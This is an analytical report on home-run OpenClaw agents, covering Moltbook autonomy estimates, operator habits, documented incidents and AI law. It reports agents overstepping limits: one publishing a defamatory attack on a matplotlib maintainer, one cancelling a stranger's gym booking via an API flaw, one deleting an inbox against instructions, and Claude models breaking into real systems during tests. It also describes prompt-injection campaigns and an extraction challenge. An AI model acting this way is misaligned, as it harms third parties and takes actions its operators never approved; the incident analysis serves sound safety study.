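Li classified accounts by how regularly they posted, using the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the time between posts divided by the mean. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 hours, has a CoV of 0.3. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. In two weeks of data, 15.3% of the accounts that had posted at least five times (9,838 of 55,932) were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. These are shares of accounts, not of posts.

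The test probably underestimates how many agents were autonomous. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts on each visit with probability p, its CoV will be √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half of its visits will have a CoV of about 0.71 and would be classed as unclear under Li's test, even though nobody prompted it. To be classed as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. A single interruption can have a larger effect. Ten gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours, perhaps because the operator's computer was off for two days, give a CoV of about 1.6, well into the human-influenced range.

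Li's main check on the method used a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to log their agents in again. Accounts with irregular timing were strongly over-represented among those that posted in the first six hours, as one would expect if people were operating them manually. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming without human help. That conflicts with the reasoning behind the check, which requires operators to reconnect scheduled agents too.

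*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of 15 to 20% of active posters having some human steering, based on posting patterns and profile disclosures. The disclosures would miss operators who hide their involvement. The study also excluded automated cryptocurrency spam, which made up 58% of the raw posts, and this may have removed many of the accounts that people controlled most closely. The share of human-steered accounts could plausibly lie anywhere between these estimates, and it depends on whether a persona file counts as steering. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that operators' files determine what the agents believe and which topics they take up, even when nobody prompts them.

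Li's most relevant finding for alignment is that none of the six widely shared themes in the posts that caused alarm started with a clearly autonomous account. Hostility to humans was rare, at 0.43% of posts before the shutdown and 0.06% afterwards. Because the timing test is weak, these findings don't prove that people wrote the hostile posts, but they do make the posts poor evidence that agents turn against humans when left alone.

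The clearer danger on Moltbook came from people who used the site to manipulate agents. Four accounts, probably under common control, wrote 32.4% of all comments, almost all of them on one day. *When Agents Talk* describes campaigns in which people got around the site's checks and planted prompt injections. According to Li, the Simula Research Laboratory found such text in 2.6% of content. If injections were scattered at random, an agent that read 50 items would come across at least one about 73% of the time:

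1 − 0.974⁵⁰ ≈ 0.73

These studies examine posts, so they can't show whether agents that came across an injection then obeyed it on their operators' machines.

Some evidence suggests that agents warn one another. Manik and Wang analysed about 39,000 Moltbook posts in early 2026 and found wording that urged some action in 18.4% of them. These posts drew replies warning against risky behaviour more often than other posts did. The researchers identified such wording with a list of terms, which can't reliably separate a dangerous command from a useful tip. The warnings also probably didn't change much. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments were direct replies to a post with no further conversation, and when one agent commented on another's post, the other commented back only about 1% of the time.

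Of the 629 accounts that Li classified as autonomous in the first period, 474 posted nothing in the second. Their operators may have shut the agents down or just stopped sending them to Moltbook. Either way, a count from launch week can greatly overstate how many agents are still active two weeks later. Single accounts can also distort the totals. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one that had posted 6,384 times in 15 days, about once every three and a half minutes. The paper did not verify that the accounts in its data were non-human.

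### The people who run the agents

Studies of operators give some idea of their motives and habits, though most use only what people write in public. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026) found that people were more inclined to use OpenClaw if they thought it was personal, intelligent and better than the alternatives. They trusted it less if they worried about privacy, risk or not understanding how it works. People adopt or avoid other software for much the same reasons.

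*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined what OpenClaw users write about handing tasks to the agent. The users saw its access to their files and accounts as the main risk, and one called system-level access "a security minefield". They tended to set limits when they installed the agent, and some put it on a separate server or ran a local model.

These precautions are sensible but have gaps. An operator who sets limits at installation can't account for the skills, memories and scheduled jobs the agent acquires later. A separate server protects the files on the operator's laptop but not the email account the operator then connects to the agent. An operator who switches to a local model for privacy also loses the provider's filters and monitoring.

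Other users describe security problems that have already happened or seem likely. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security into a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Of 521 weaknesses, 35.3% concerned access, such as permissions broad enough for the agent to do things nobody intended. Exposed information or interfaces made up 18.4% and injection 16.7%. These figures cover only what users notice and report. Users are unlikely to notice an agent slowly becoming less careful, so such drift would rarely appear in the data even if it were common.

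People who write about their agent's security are probably also more careful than average. James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that far too many users install OpenClaw on personal devices without isolating it first. This was his impression rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the number of exposed gateways.

The best evidence on how closely people watch their agents comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners who use AI agents. How closely they monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how far they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. They cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. Home operators have less training and no employer who requires them to check, so they may well watch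 less. Laboratory studies can't settle whether they do. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), for example, students used OpenClaw for under an hour on a machine full of invented documents, with a researcher's schedule to keep them attentive.

Fatigue is likely to be worse with a persistent agent than with the tools those practitioners use, because the agent sends reports even when no one has asked it for anything. One user in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* noted that OpenClaw "always sends me a Telegram message after each run", even when it has found nothing new. On a half-hourly schedule that would be 48 messages a day, and an operator who mutes them overnight will also miss any important message sent during that time.

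## Documented incidents and what they can prove

When a home-built agent makes a mistake, its operator will usually correct it and tell nobody. A case becomes public if the agent harms someone who speaks up, or if the operator decides to write about it. Several cases became public in 2026, and two are documented in enough detail to examine closely.

### MJ Rathbun and the rejected code

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python graphing library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on the project, rejected it, as he recounts in his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had written up this task as practice for beginners. Describing and measuring the improvement had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers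 later decided that the speed gain varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words that attacked his reputation and tried to shame him into accepting the code. Some of the post's factual claims were invented. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

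The attack persuaded some people. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked to the agent's blog rather than to his own account or the original discussion. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and apologised.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a kind of "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to set up and manage its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, and to blog often so that the operator could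 read along without getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told it to "act more professional".

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out. One line of the account, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", means the opposite if taken literally, but it stands between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not". The whole case depends on the operator's statement, however, and the operator is anonymous.

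Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. The account then became inactive.

### How likely it is that the agent acted alone

Shambaugh sets out three explanations and gives his odds for each.

**The agent acted without direction (75%).** It was publicly active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The code submission, the attack and the apology all came within that period, with the attack published eight hours in. The agent researched and wrote posts of around 1,000 words faster than a person could have by hand. The posts read like machine-written text, whereas the operator's account has spelling mistakes, a wandering style and a different kind of apostrophe. The apology and the absence of further attacks don't suggest a troll.

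**The operator ordered or approved the attack (20%).** The operator could have sent the agent messages at any point in those 59 hours, and may have invented the account and the persona file that came with it. They waited six days and offered only a half-hearted apology. Someone could also have profited from a RATHBUN cryptocurrency that appeared an hour or two after the story began to spread, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists unconnected to the agent probably created it.

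**A person posed as an agent, or prompted a chatbot by hand (5%).** No agent was known to have done anything like this before. Shambaugh also cites Li's Moltbook study for the claim that people posing as bots produced about 54% of activity there, but Li's figure is the share of accounts that posted at irregular times, which is weak evidence of human control.

Most of the evidence for the first explanation counts only against the third. Fifty-nine hours of activity without sleep show that software was running, and the style of the posts shows that a model wrote them. Neither shows whether someone typed a one-line instruction in the seventh hour. The evidence on that question consists of the operator's word, some guesswork about motives, and a comment by the agent saying that its operator gave guidance only after the incident. The comment is poor evidence because the agent also said in it that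 it had deployed itself. Shambaugh considered the comment confused and advised against relying on it. The gap between 75% and 20% therefore depends mainly on how far one believes the operator, who is a stranger.

Some readers of the blog didn't believe the stranger. One, commenting as Évelyne, found the attack too different in tone from the agent's other posts, and had seen Claude Opus fail to stay in character with much simpler personas. She suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent and had taken the rejection personally. Another reader, ag, thought it far more likely that a human had wanted to punish the maintainers.

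This second sceptic, ag, also answered Shambaugh's argument that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when used on their own websites, while the OpenClaw agent wrote one readily. ag replied that nobody would have asked for a hit piece, but for an emotional response arguing against discrimination. This is a good objection, and it makes the case weak evidence of a lost safeguard. To show that the scaffold made the difference, someone would have to give the same model the same request on its own website and in OpenClaw.

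A third reader, however, pointed out that Shambaugh's rejection had cited the agent's own website, which said that MJ Rathbun was not a person. If a model treats the rejection as a problem to solve, another post on that website is a fairly natural next step, even if no human held a grudge.

Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters little to the public, since harassment is bad whether or not anyone ordered it. That is true for the people an agent attacks, but ordered and unordered harassment call for different responses. This attack was misuse if the operator ordered it and probably misalignment if they did not. The misalignment reading is complicated because the operator left the agent running and the post online for days, which makes it hard to call the attack something they would not accept.

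### Who wrote the persona file

The persona file that the operator published begins by telling the agent "Your a scientific programming God!" It also includes instructions to have strong opinions and "Don't stand down" when right, a line about championing free speech, and the rule "Don't be an asshole". It doesn't mention retaliation or contain any of the elaborate tricks that people use to jailbreak models. A blogger whom Shambaugh quotes, Theahura, called it "a very tame configuration".

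If the operator wrote these lines, the agent attacked because the operator had carelessly configured it to be combative. The misspellings suggest the operator did write them, since a model would be unlikely to write "Your a" or "ammendment" unprompted. The operator also has a reason to play down their own part.

The agent may instead have written much of the file itself. OpenClaw's default persona file tells the agent that the file is "yours to evolve", and many lines in this one read as if a model wrote them. The operator said they did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared or changed, and that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. If the agent did write much of the file, the attack resulted from drift. But the file also told the agent to inform its user of any change, so the operator should have heard about the edits unless the agent ignored the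 instruction or the operator ignored the message.

Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote several lines, the agent added others, and nobody paid much attention. Who wrote the lines matters for prevention, because better advice and templates could help operators who write files like this one but would do little about an agent that rewrites its own. In that case, the operator would need to lock the file, as Wilson and colleagues did in their Moltbook experiment, or at least keep old versions.

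A dated history of SOUL.md would probably have settled the question, and Shambaugh publicly asked for one. He got only the final text, once in the operator's account and once in a post by the agent that lacked the last few lines. The match between the two copies adds little evidence, because the operator could also publish on the agent's blog. Rerunning the episode would be difficult too, because an experimenter would need the memory files and would have to know which of several models was running that night.

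### The gym waitlist

ABC News in Australia reported the second case on 10 August 2026, but it had happened in April. Andrew Bird, who runs a company that makes AI software for documents, had an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. He talked to it over WhatsApp and had already used it for email, his calendar and restaurant bookings. He asked it to get him into popular classes at his gym in Melbourne.

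The agent found that the booking software's API, its interface for other programs, accepted bookings months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent replied that the API did not check who was cancelling a reservation, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which carries the BBC's report. "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", it wrote, and Bird was now third. He asked it to reverse the cancellation, but it could not. He then had it write a report about the flaw.

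Accounts differ on what Bird asked. The BBC reports that he wondered whether the agent could move him up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked it to do so. The agent's behavior was misaligned in either case. A hotel guest who asks for a better room may well expect the clerk to act, but not to evict someone. Bird also tried to undo the cancellation, which shows that he did not accept it and makes the case clearer than MJ Rathbun's.

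The evidence comes almost entirely from Bird. He first wrote about the incident on his company's website, in a post he has since deleted without explaining why. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird says that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, but not that it had cancelled one. That claim emerged four months later. He may have left it out at first because he was embarrassed, or the story may have become exaggerated as it was retold. He declined to speak to the BBC, and Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that neither Anthropic nor the maker of the booking software had responded to requests for comment. If Bird still has the agent's transcripts, they could settle whether it cancelled a reservation.

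TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) describes how Aikido, a security company, recreated the situation. Aikido built an imitation booking system with both flaws, connected it to an April version of OpenClaw running Opus 4.6, and held ten conversations modelled on Bird's. The researchers never told the agent to exploit a vulnerability. It broke the booking limit in nine conversations, five of those times after the user's first message, and cancelled another user's reservation in two.

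This makes Bird's story much more believable. It also gives some idea of how often the agent would do the same thing again, though two cancellations in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Cancelling a stranger's reservation is more serious than exceeding the one-week limit, because it takes something from another person. Aikido's system enforced the limit only on the website, so an agent that used the API met no barrier.

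Aikido tested one version of OpenClaw on one invented application and left the model's extra reasoning off. It expects the model would have refused more often with reasoning on. Still, the result bears on which safety properties home-built agents lose. Opus 4.6 ran on its provider's computers with its safety training intact, but Anthropic had warned in the safety report published with the model that it could be "overly agentic" and take risky actions without asking. An operator who used this model therefore took on a known weakness that the scaffold had no check for. An approval step before each cancellation would probably have been enough.

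### Other cases

More ordinary accidents have also become public. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to wait for her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She believed that the size of the inbox had forced OpenClaw to compress the conversation, which removed her instruction. The same month, a cryptocurrency agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens nominally worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to a stranger on X who had asked for a small sum for a relative's medical treatment. Its developer blamed a failed session, after which the agent had lost track of its wallet balance.

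Other cases are misuse, or probably misuse. Also in February, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked the automated build systems of several open-source projects. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. If that is true, it was set up to look for weaknesses. iTnews' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which a hacker broke into scores of websites. The targets included online shops in Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States. The agents were doing what their operator wanted, so the case shows how cheap such attacks have become, but it is not evidence about whether agents turn on their owners.

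Failed attacks rarely make the news. One exception is a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval gave an OpenClaw agent some secrets and invited people to extract them by email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded (Willison, 2026). The agent ran on Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against revealing credentials, changing its own files or running commands in response to an email. The challenge cost Irarrázaval $500 in model use, and Google suspended the agent's account because it received so much mail.

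| Case | Model and set-up | Instruction given | Harm | Noticed by; how it ended | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun: misalignment or misuse, unresolved | Several providers' models, private scaffold | Fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it | Public attack on a volunteer | The victim; the account went quiet after he asked for a shutdown | Public posts and activity data; anonymous operator |
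| Gym waitlist: misalignment | Claude Opus 4.6, private scaffold on a hosted model | Book classes; move up a waitlist if possible | A stranger lost a waitlist place | The operator, from the agent's own message; not reversible | One named witness; partly reproduced |
| Deleted inbox: misalignment | Model unclear, private scaffold | Suggest deletions and wait for approval | Lost email | The operator; she stopped it at the computer | Her own posts |
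| Lobstar Wilde: misalignment, perhaps encouraged by an outsider | Model unclear, private scaffold | Trade and post on social media | Lost tokens | Onlookers and the developer; a single transfer | Public transaction; cause reported by the developer |
| hackerbot-claw: probably misuse | Claude Opus 4.5 by its own description | Apparently to find exploitable projects | Intrusions into code projects | Maintainers and security researchers; projects removed weak build steps | Public code and logs; unknown operator |
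| Email challenge: outside attack, by invitation | Claude Opus 4.6, private scaffold on a hosted model | Never reveal secrets because of an email | No leak; costs and a suspended account | The operator, who was watching throughout | Operator's count of attempts |

None of the 6,000 attempts in the email challenge succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, a true success rate above about 0.05% per attempt would be unlikely. That is far below the 40% to 75% that Wei and colleagues measured with material planted in OpenClaw. However, their agents came across the material during normal work, while Irarrázaval's agent had a specific warning about email. Having thousands of hostile messages in the inbox may also have made each new one easier to recognise.

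Opus 4.6 withstood thousands of people who tried to trick it, but in two of Aikido's ten conversations it cancelled a stranger's reservation even though nobody was trying to trick it. The agents in the trial by Shapira and colleagues had a similar weakness.

### What a laboratory can find out afterwards

Some serious incidents have involved agents run by AI laboratories rather than by individuals. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. In each case, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which requires a model to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at a testing partner had left a connection open. The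 models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in tests of this kind.

According to TechSpot, the three incidents covered six runs and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. That gives

6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.004%

or about one run in 23,500. It says little about home agents, which seldom have orders to break into anything, and Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September. But no such calculation is possible for OpenClaw agents in general, because nobody holds the transcripts of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

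In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which used the records to examine why the models behaved as they did. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Someone with only the victims' evidence could not have reached either conclusion, since both depend on what the model had seen and written before it acted.

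A company that investigates itself has reasons to be lenient, so Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Shambaugh, by comparison, had a spreadsheet of public GitHub activity, which he built with instructions from a stranger who answered his request for help.

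These incidents also show that a laboratory can fail badly at prevention. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by UK AISI. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration can't explain that case. A laboratory is better placed to establish afterwards what happened, but only if it is willing to investigate and publish.

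Home operators could have much the same advantage on a small scale. Fraile Navarro used a backup to work out how the agent Paul had lost its persona. MJ Rathbun's operator may have had equally good records, but nobody could make the operator share any.

### What incident databases record

Two public databases list the gym case, and neither adds a new witness. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1642*, has a named editor. It describes the roles of Bird, Anthropic and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, as "alleged", and states that the agent "reportedly" removed someone from the waitlist. Its two reports are Bird's deleted post and ABC's article about him, so a researcher who used the number of reports as a measure of confirmation would count Bird twice.

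The database's rules also make it unsuitable for counting how often something goes wrong. It only includes incidents that have already been reported elsewhere. If a later incident has the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one, the editors can file it as a variant of the first. This is sensible for a catalogue of ways that AI can go wrong, but if a thousand OpenClaw agents cancelled strangers' reservations, the database might still count one incident. Related cases are also hard to find. The database suggests similar incidents by comparing the wording of entries, and for the gym case it suggests Amazon's biased hiring tool and a 2014 case in which a computer program dismissed an employee.

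The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on automation, and the summary in its *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) is AI-generated. The summary states the exploit as fact, and the explanation beneath it says that someone "used and misused" the AI system to exploit a vulnerability. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cybersecurity agency, presents the same news as an example of "goal misalignment", in which the agent did what the user wanted in a way the user had not approved (ASD, 2026). ASD's reading fits the reported facts better. Anyone who used the OECD's labels to compare misuse with misalignment would wrongly count this case as misuse.

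*Replication of Agentic Security Events* uses the most useful method of collection, which is to rebuild each incident and pair it with a control. Aikido rebuilt the gym incident, but without a control. Rebuilding can show that a reported failure is possible and what causes it, but researchers can only rebuild cases that somebody chose to report.

### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

The number of public cases depends on three things:

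public cases = months of agent use × harmful acts per month × share that become public

Very different rates of harm can produce the same number of public incidents. Suppose 100,000 agents ran for ten months, for a total of one million agent-months. If 1% of them did something harmful each month, there would be 10,000 harmful acts, and if one in a thousand became public, there would be ten public cases. There would also be ten if the monthly rate were 0.01%, a hundred times lower, and one act in ten became public.

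The share of incidents that becomes public is probably small, and it varies with the kind of harm. The person who lost a waitlist place in Melbourne may never have learned why. But Shambaugh describes himself as "uniquely well-prepared". He already followed OpenClaw, recognised his attacker as an agent, and had hours free that same day to draft a rebuttal. A victim without those advantages might have assumed an angry human had written the post.

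News value also affects which incidents get reported. Few people noticed the gym story in April, when it was a post on a company website. It became news later, during a run of disclosures by the laboratories about their own models' break-ins, and most of its appeal is that it involves a Pilates class. An agent that slowly fills its memory file with mistakes has no comparable appeal, so the absence of such stories is no evidence that drift is rare.

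Operators decide much of what gets reported. Some will hide a failure that could make them liable. Others gain from a good story because it helps them promote a cryptocurrency or sell AI software. Bird works in the industry and used his experience to argue that the dangers of Anthropic's Mythos were real. That doesn't make him unreliable, but his account would be stronger evidence with the log attached.

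Public attention also contaminates the record once a case is famous. Readers of Shambaugh's blog noticed that people had filled MJ Rathbun's GitHub pages with prompt injections and with a string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue. Shambaugh had thought safety filters were stopping chatbots from discussing his case, but the string may be the real reason. Anything the agent did after that was partly a response to this attention, so its later comments are weaker evidence of how it behaved on the night of the attack.

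### How many cases involved open weights

None of the six cases in the table is known to have involved an open-weight model, modified or not. Claude was the model in the gym case and the email challenge, and also in the repository attacks if the account's profile was accurate. MJ Rathbun used several providers, one of which may well have been serving an open model. The clearest example of harmful behaviour by a model with modified weights is still the plan to defraud Will Knight, which came from a journalist's deliberate trial.

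Claude seems over-represented among the incidents, since OpenClaw agents on OpenRouter mostly use models from DeepSeek, StepFun and MiniMax, and rarely use Claude. OpenRouter's figures leave out operators who connect to Anthropic directly, and the best-known incidents date from the first half of the year, when operators may have used different models. These limitations don't seem to explain all of the difference.

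One possible reason is capability. An agent has to be fairly good at programming to discover that a booking system doesn't check who is cancelling, and a weaker model might have reported that the class was full. Another is that people who write publicly about their agents tend to buy the best-known models. Failures of open-weight models may also be harder to notice from outside, because someone who runs an uncensored model for privacy is unlikely to blog about its failures, and no provider has a copy of the conversation.

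The incidents therefore can't show whether agents on uncensored models are more dangerous than others. But the waitlist incident shows that an agent can harm a stranger even when nobody has removed its model's refusals, since Opus 4.6 still had all of its safety training.

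## Laws, platform rules and community norms

Home operators are subject to the same laws as everyone else, including those on defamation and hacking. Governments have begun to pass laws on AI, but these mostly apply to companies that train very large models or sell AI products, and almost none cover someone who runs an agent at home as a hobby.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses one. *Article 2* exempts deployers who are individuals using AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity". *Recital 13*, an explanatory note to the Act, repeats this exemption and states that a system may affect people other than its deployer, but provides no protections for them.

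The exemption covers using an agent, but perhaps not building one. Under the Act, a person can put a system into service for their "own use", so someone who combines OpenClaw with a model and a persona file might count as the provider of a new system. Even then, the heavy duties on providers concern high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the main remaining duty would be to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI. A separate exemption for free and open-source systems covers OpenClaw itself, but it does not extend to high-risk uses, banned practices or the transparency rules that require this disclosure.

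The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that agents run on. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies such a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This guidance isn't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on it.

The full guidelines, which the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, include a method for estimating computing power from a model's architecture. A common rule of thumb is

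training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Suppose a developer trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and a hobbyist then fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals:

Original training: 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴

One third of that: 6 × 10²³

Fine-tuning: 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸

The hobbyist used less than 1/300,000 of the computing needed to reach the threshold. For people who can't estimate the original figure, the law firm Freshfields describes a fallback threshold, which is a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models. That is still about 18,000 times what the hobbyist used. Editing the weights directly takes even less computing, so probably none of the thousand or so people who publish uncensored models count as providers by this test.

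The threshold measures how much work went into a modification, regardless of its effect on the model's safety. A test based on whether the model had become less likely to refuse harmful requests would fit the risk better but be hard to apply. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes also weakens refusals, so the test would apply to people who only wanted a more consistent character, and someone would have to test thousands of variants.

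The Act does apply to the developers of leading open-weight models. Open-source providers are exempt from most of the documentation requirements unless their model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. These duties are probably the Act's main effect on home-built agents. They can improve the model that an operator downloads, but have almost no influence on what the operator does with it.

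### Size thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its most demanding duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

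Neither law exempts individuals as such. The New York State Senate's text defines "person" to include individuals, but a hobbyist would have to spend an enormous sum on computing to qualify as a frontier developer. Both laws count the computing power that the person used, so the computing power used to train a frontier model doesn't count toward the total of a hobbyist who fine-tunes it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies are not frontier developers either if they only use, host or build on other people's models.

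Both laws still apply to a developer when its model is used in a private agent. They define deploying a model as making it available for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which covers open-weight releases as well as hosted models. The developer of an open-weight frontier model therefore has to publish a transparency report by the time it releases the weights. It also has to report critical incidents it discovers later, but it will rarely discover those that happen on private users' computers.

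The bar for a critical incident is also very high. Most of the definition concerns death, bodily injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). Members of the public can report such incidents in both states, but the authorities only have to review reports from developers. California's legislators wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that more legislation might then be needed.

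### The autonomy defence in California

Another California law, AB 316, has no size threshold. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed someone. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section covers all four set-ups, including both the person who removed a model's refusals and the operator who downloaded the result.

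The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It removes one defense without creating a new claim, so the victim still has to prove defamation, negligence or another existing claim. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can argue that someone else was partly at fault. For instance, an operator might blame the model's developer, who might in turn point to the operator's persona file.

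### China's advice on OpenClaw

*Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) describes advice for individual users that China's national computer emergency centre and an industry association published in March. The advice is to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device, or in a virtual machine or container, without administrator rights, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it. These are sensible security precautions, but they don't prevent an agent from harming other people, for example by defaming them.

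A more detailed draft practice guide followed. It covers installation, configuration, use and removal, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026) records a consultation that closed on 15 April and lists no final version. The guidance on removal is useful because scheduled jobs can easily keep running after their operator loses interest.

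In May, three Chinese government bodies issued broader policy opinions on agents, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The opinions distinguish decisions only the user may make, those the agent may make with authorisation, and those it may make alone. The user must keep the final say. Regulators can require filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors, but everyday entertainment and office uses depend on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A hobby agent would presumably count as an everyday use.

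China has put firmer pressure on companies. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps before rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July. Some users who lose a custom character may rebuild it on their own computer, where no company monitors it or can disable it.

### One defamatory post under each law

Suppose Dana runs an OpenClaw agent as a hobby, using an open-weight model that a stranger has modified to remove its refusals. The agent publishes a blog post that falsely accuses Lee, a named volunteer, of taking bribes. Dana didn't ask for the post or read it. The table shows what each measure would have required of her if she lived where it applies. It treats New York's law as already in force.

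| Measure | Before the post | After the post |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing as a user; at most, make clear that the agent is an AI | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing; the harm is far below the reporting threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing; the act also gives victims no right to sue |
| California's AB 316 | Nothing | If Lee sues, Dana can't argue that the AI acted autonomously |
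| China's March advice and May opinions | Advice to isolate the agent; a principle that the user has the final say | No specific duty; Lee would need an ordinary claim |

If Dana lived in the EU, data protection law would probably protect Lee more than the AI Act, which doesn't replace it. Both laws exempt purely personal activity, but in 2003 the EU's highest court held that a Swedish church volunteer lost the data protection exemption by writing about her colleagues on a public web page. Lee could therefore ask Dana to correct or erase the false claims. Courts might one day read the AI Act's similar wording the same way, in which case running an agent that writes a public blog would not count as purely personal activity.

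### Defamation, negligence and computer misuse

Lee's main remedy would be to sue for defamation. In the United States, he would have to prove that the post made a false statement of fact about him, that other people read it, and that Dana was at fault. To prove fault, a private person usually has to show carelessness, while a public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

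An inattentive operator fares very differently under the two standards. If Lee is a private person, Dana's decision to let an agent publish unread posts about real people is evidence against her. If he is a public figure, not having read the post may help her, since she can hardly have known it was false. AB 316 doesn't settle this, because Lee must prove fault whatever defence Dana raises. In either case, her position would probably get worse if she learned of the post and left it online, as MJ Rathbun's operator did for days.

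In an early American ruling, a Georgia court in 2025 dismissed radio host Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. MJ Rathbun's public post differs in that many readers did believe it.

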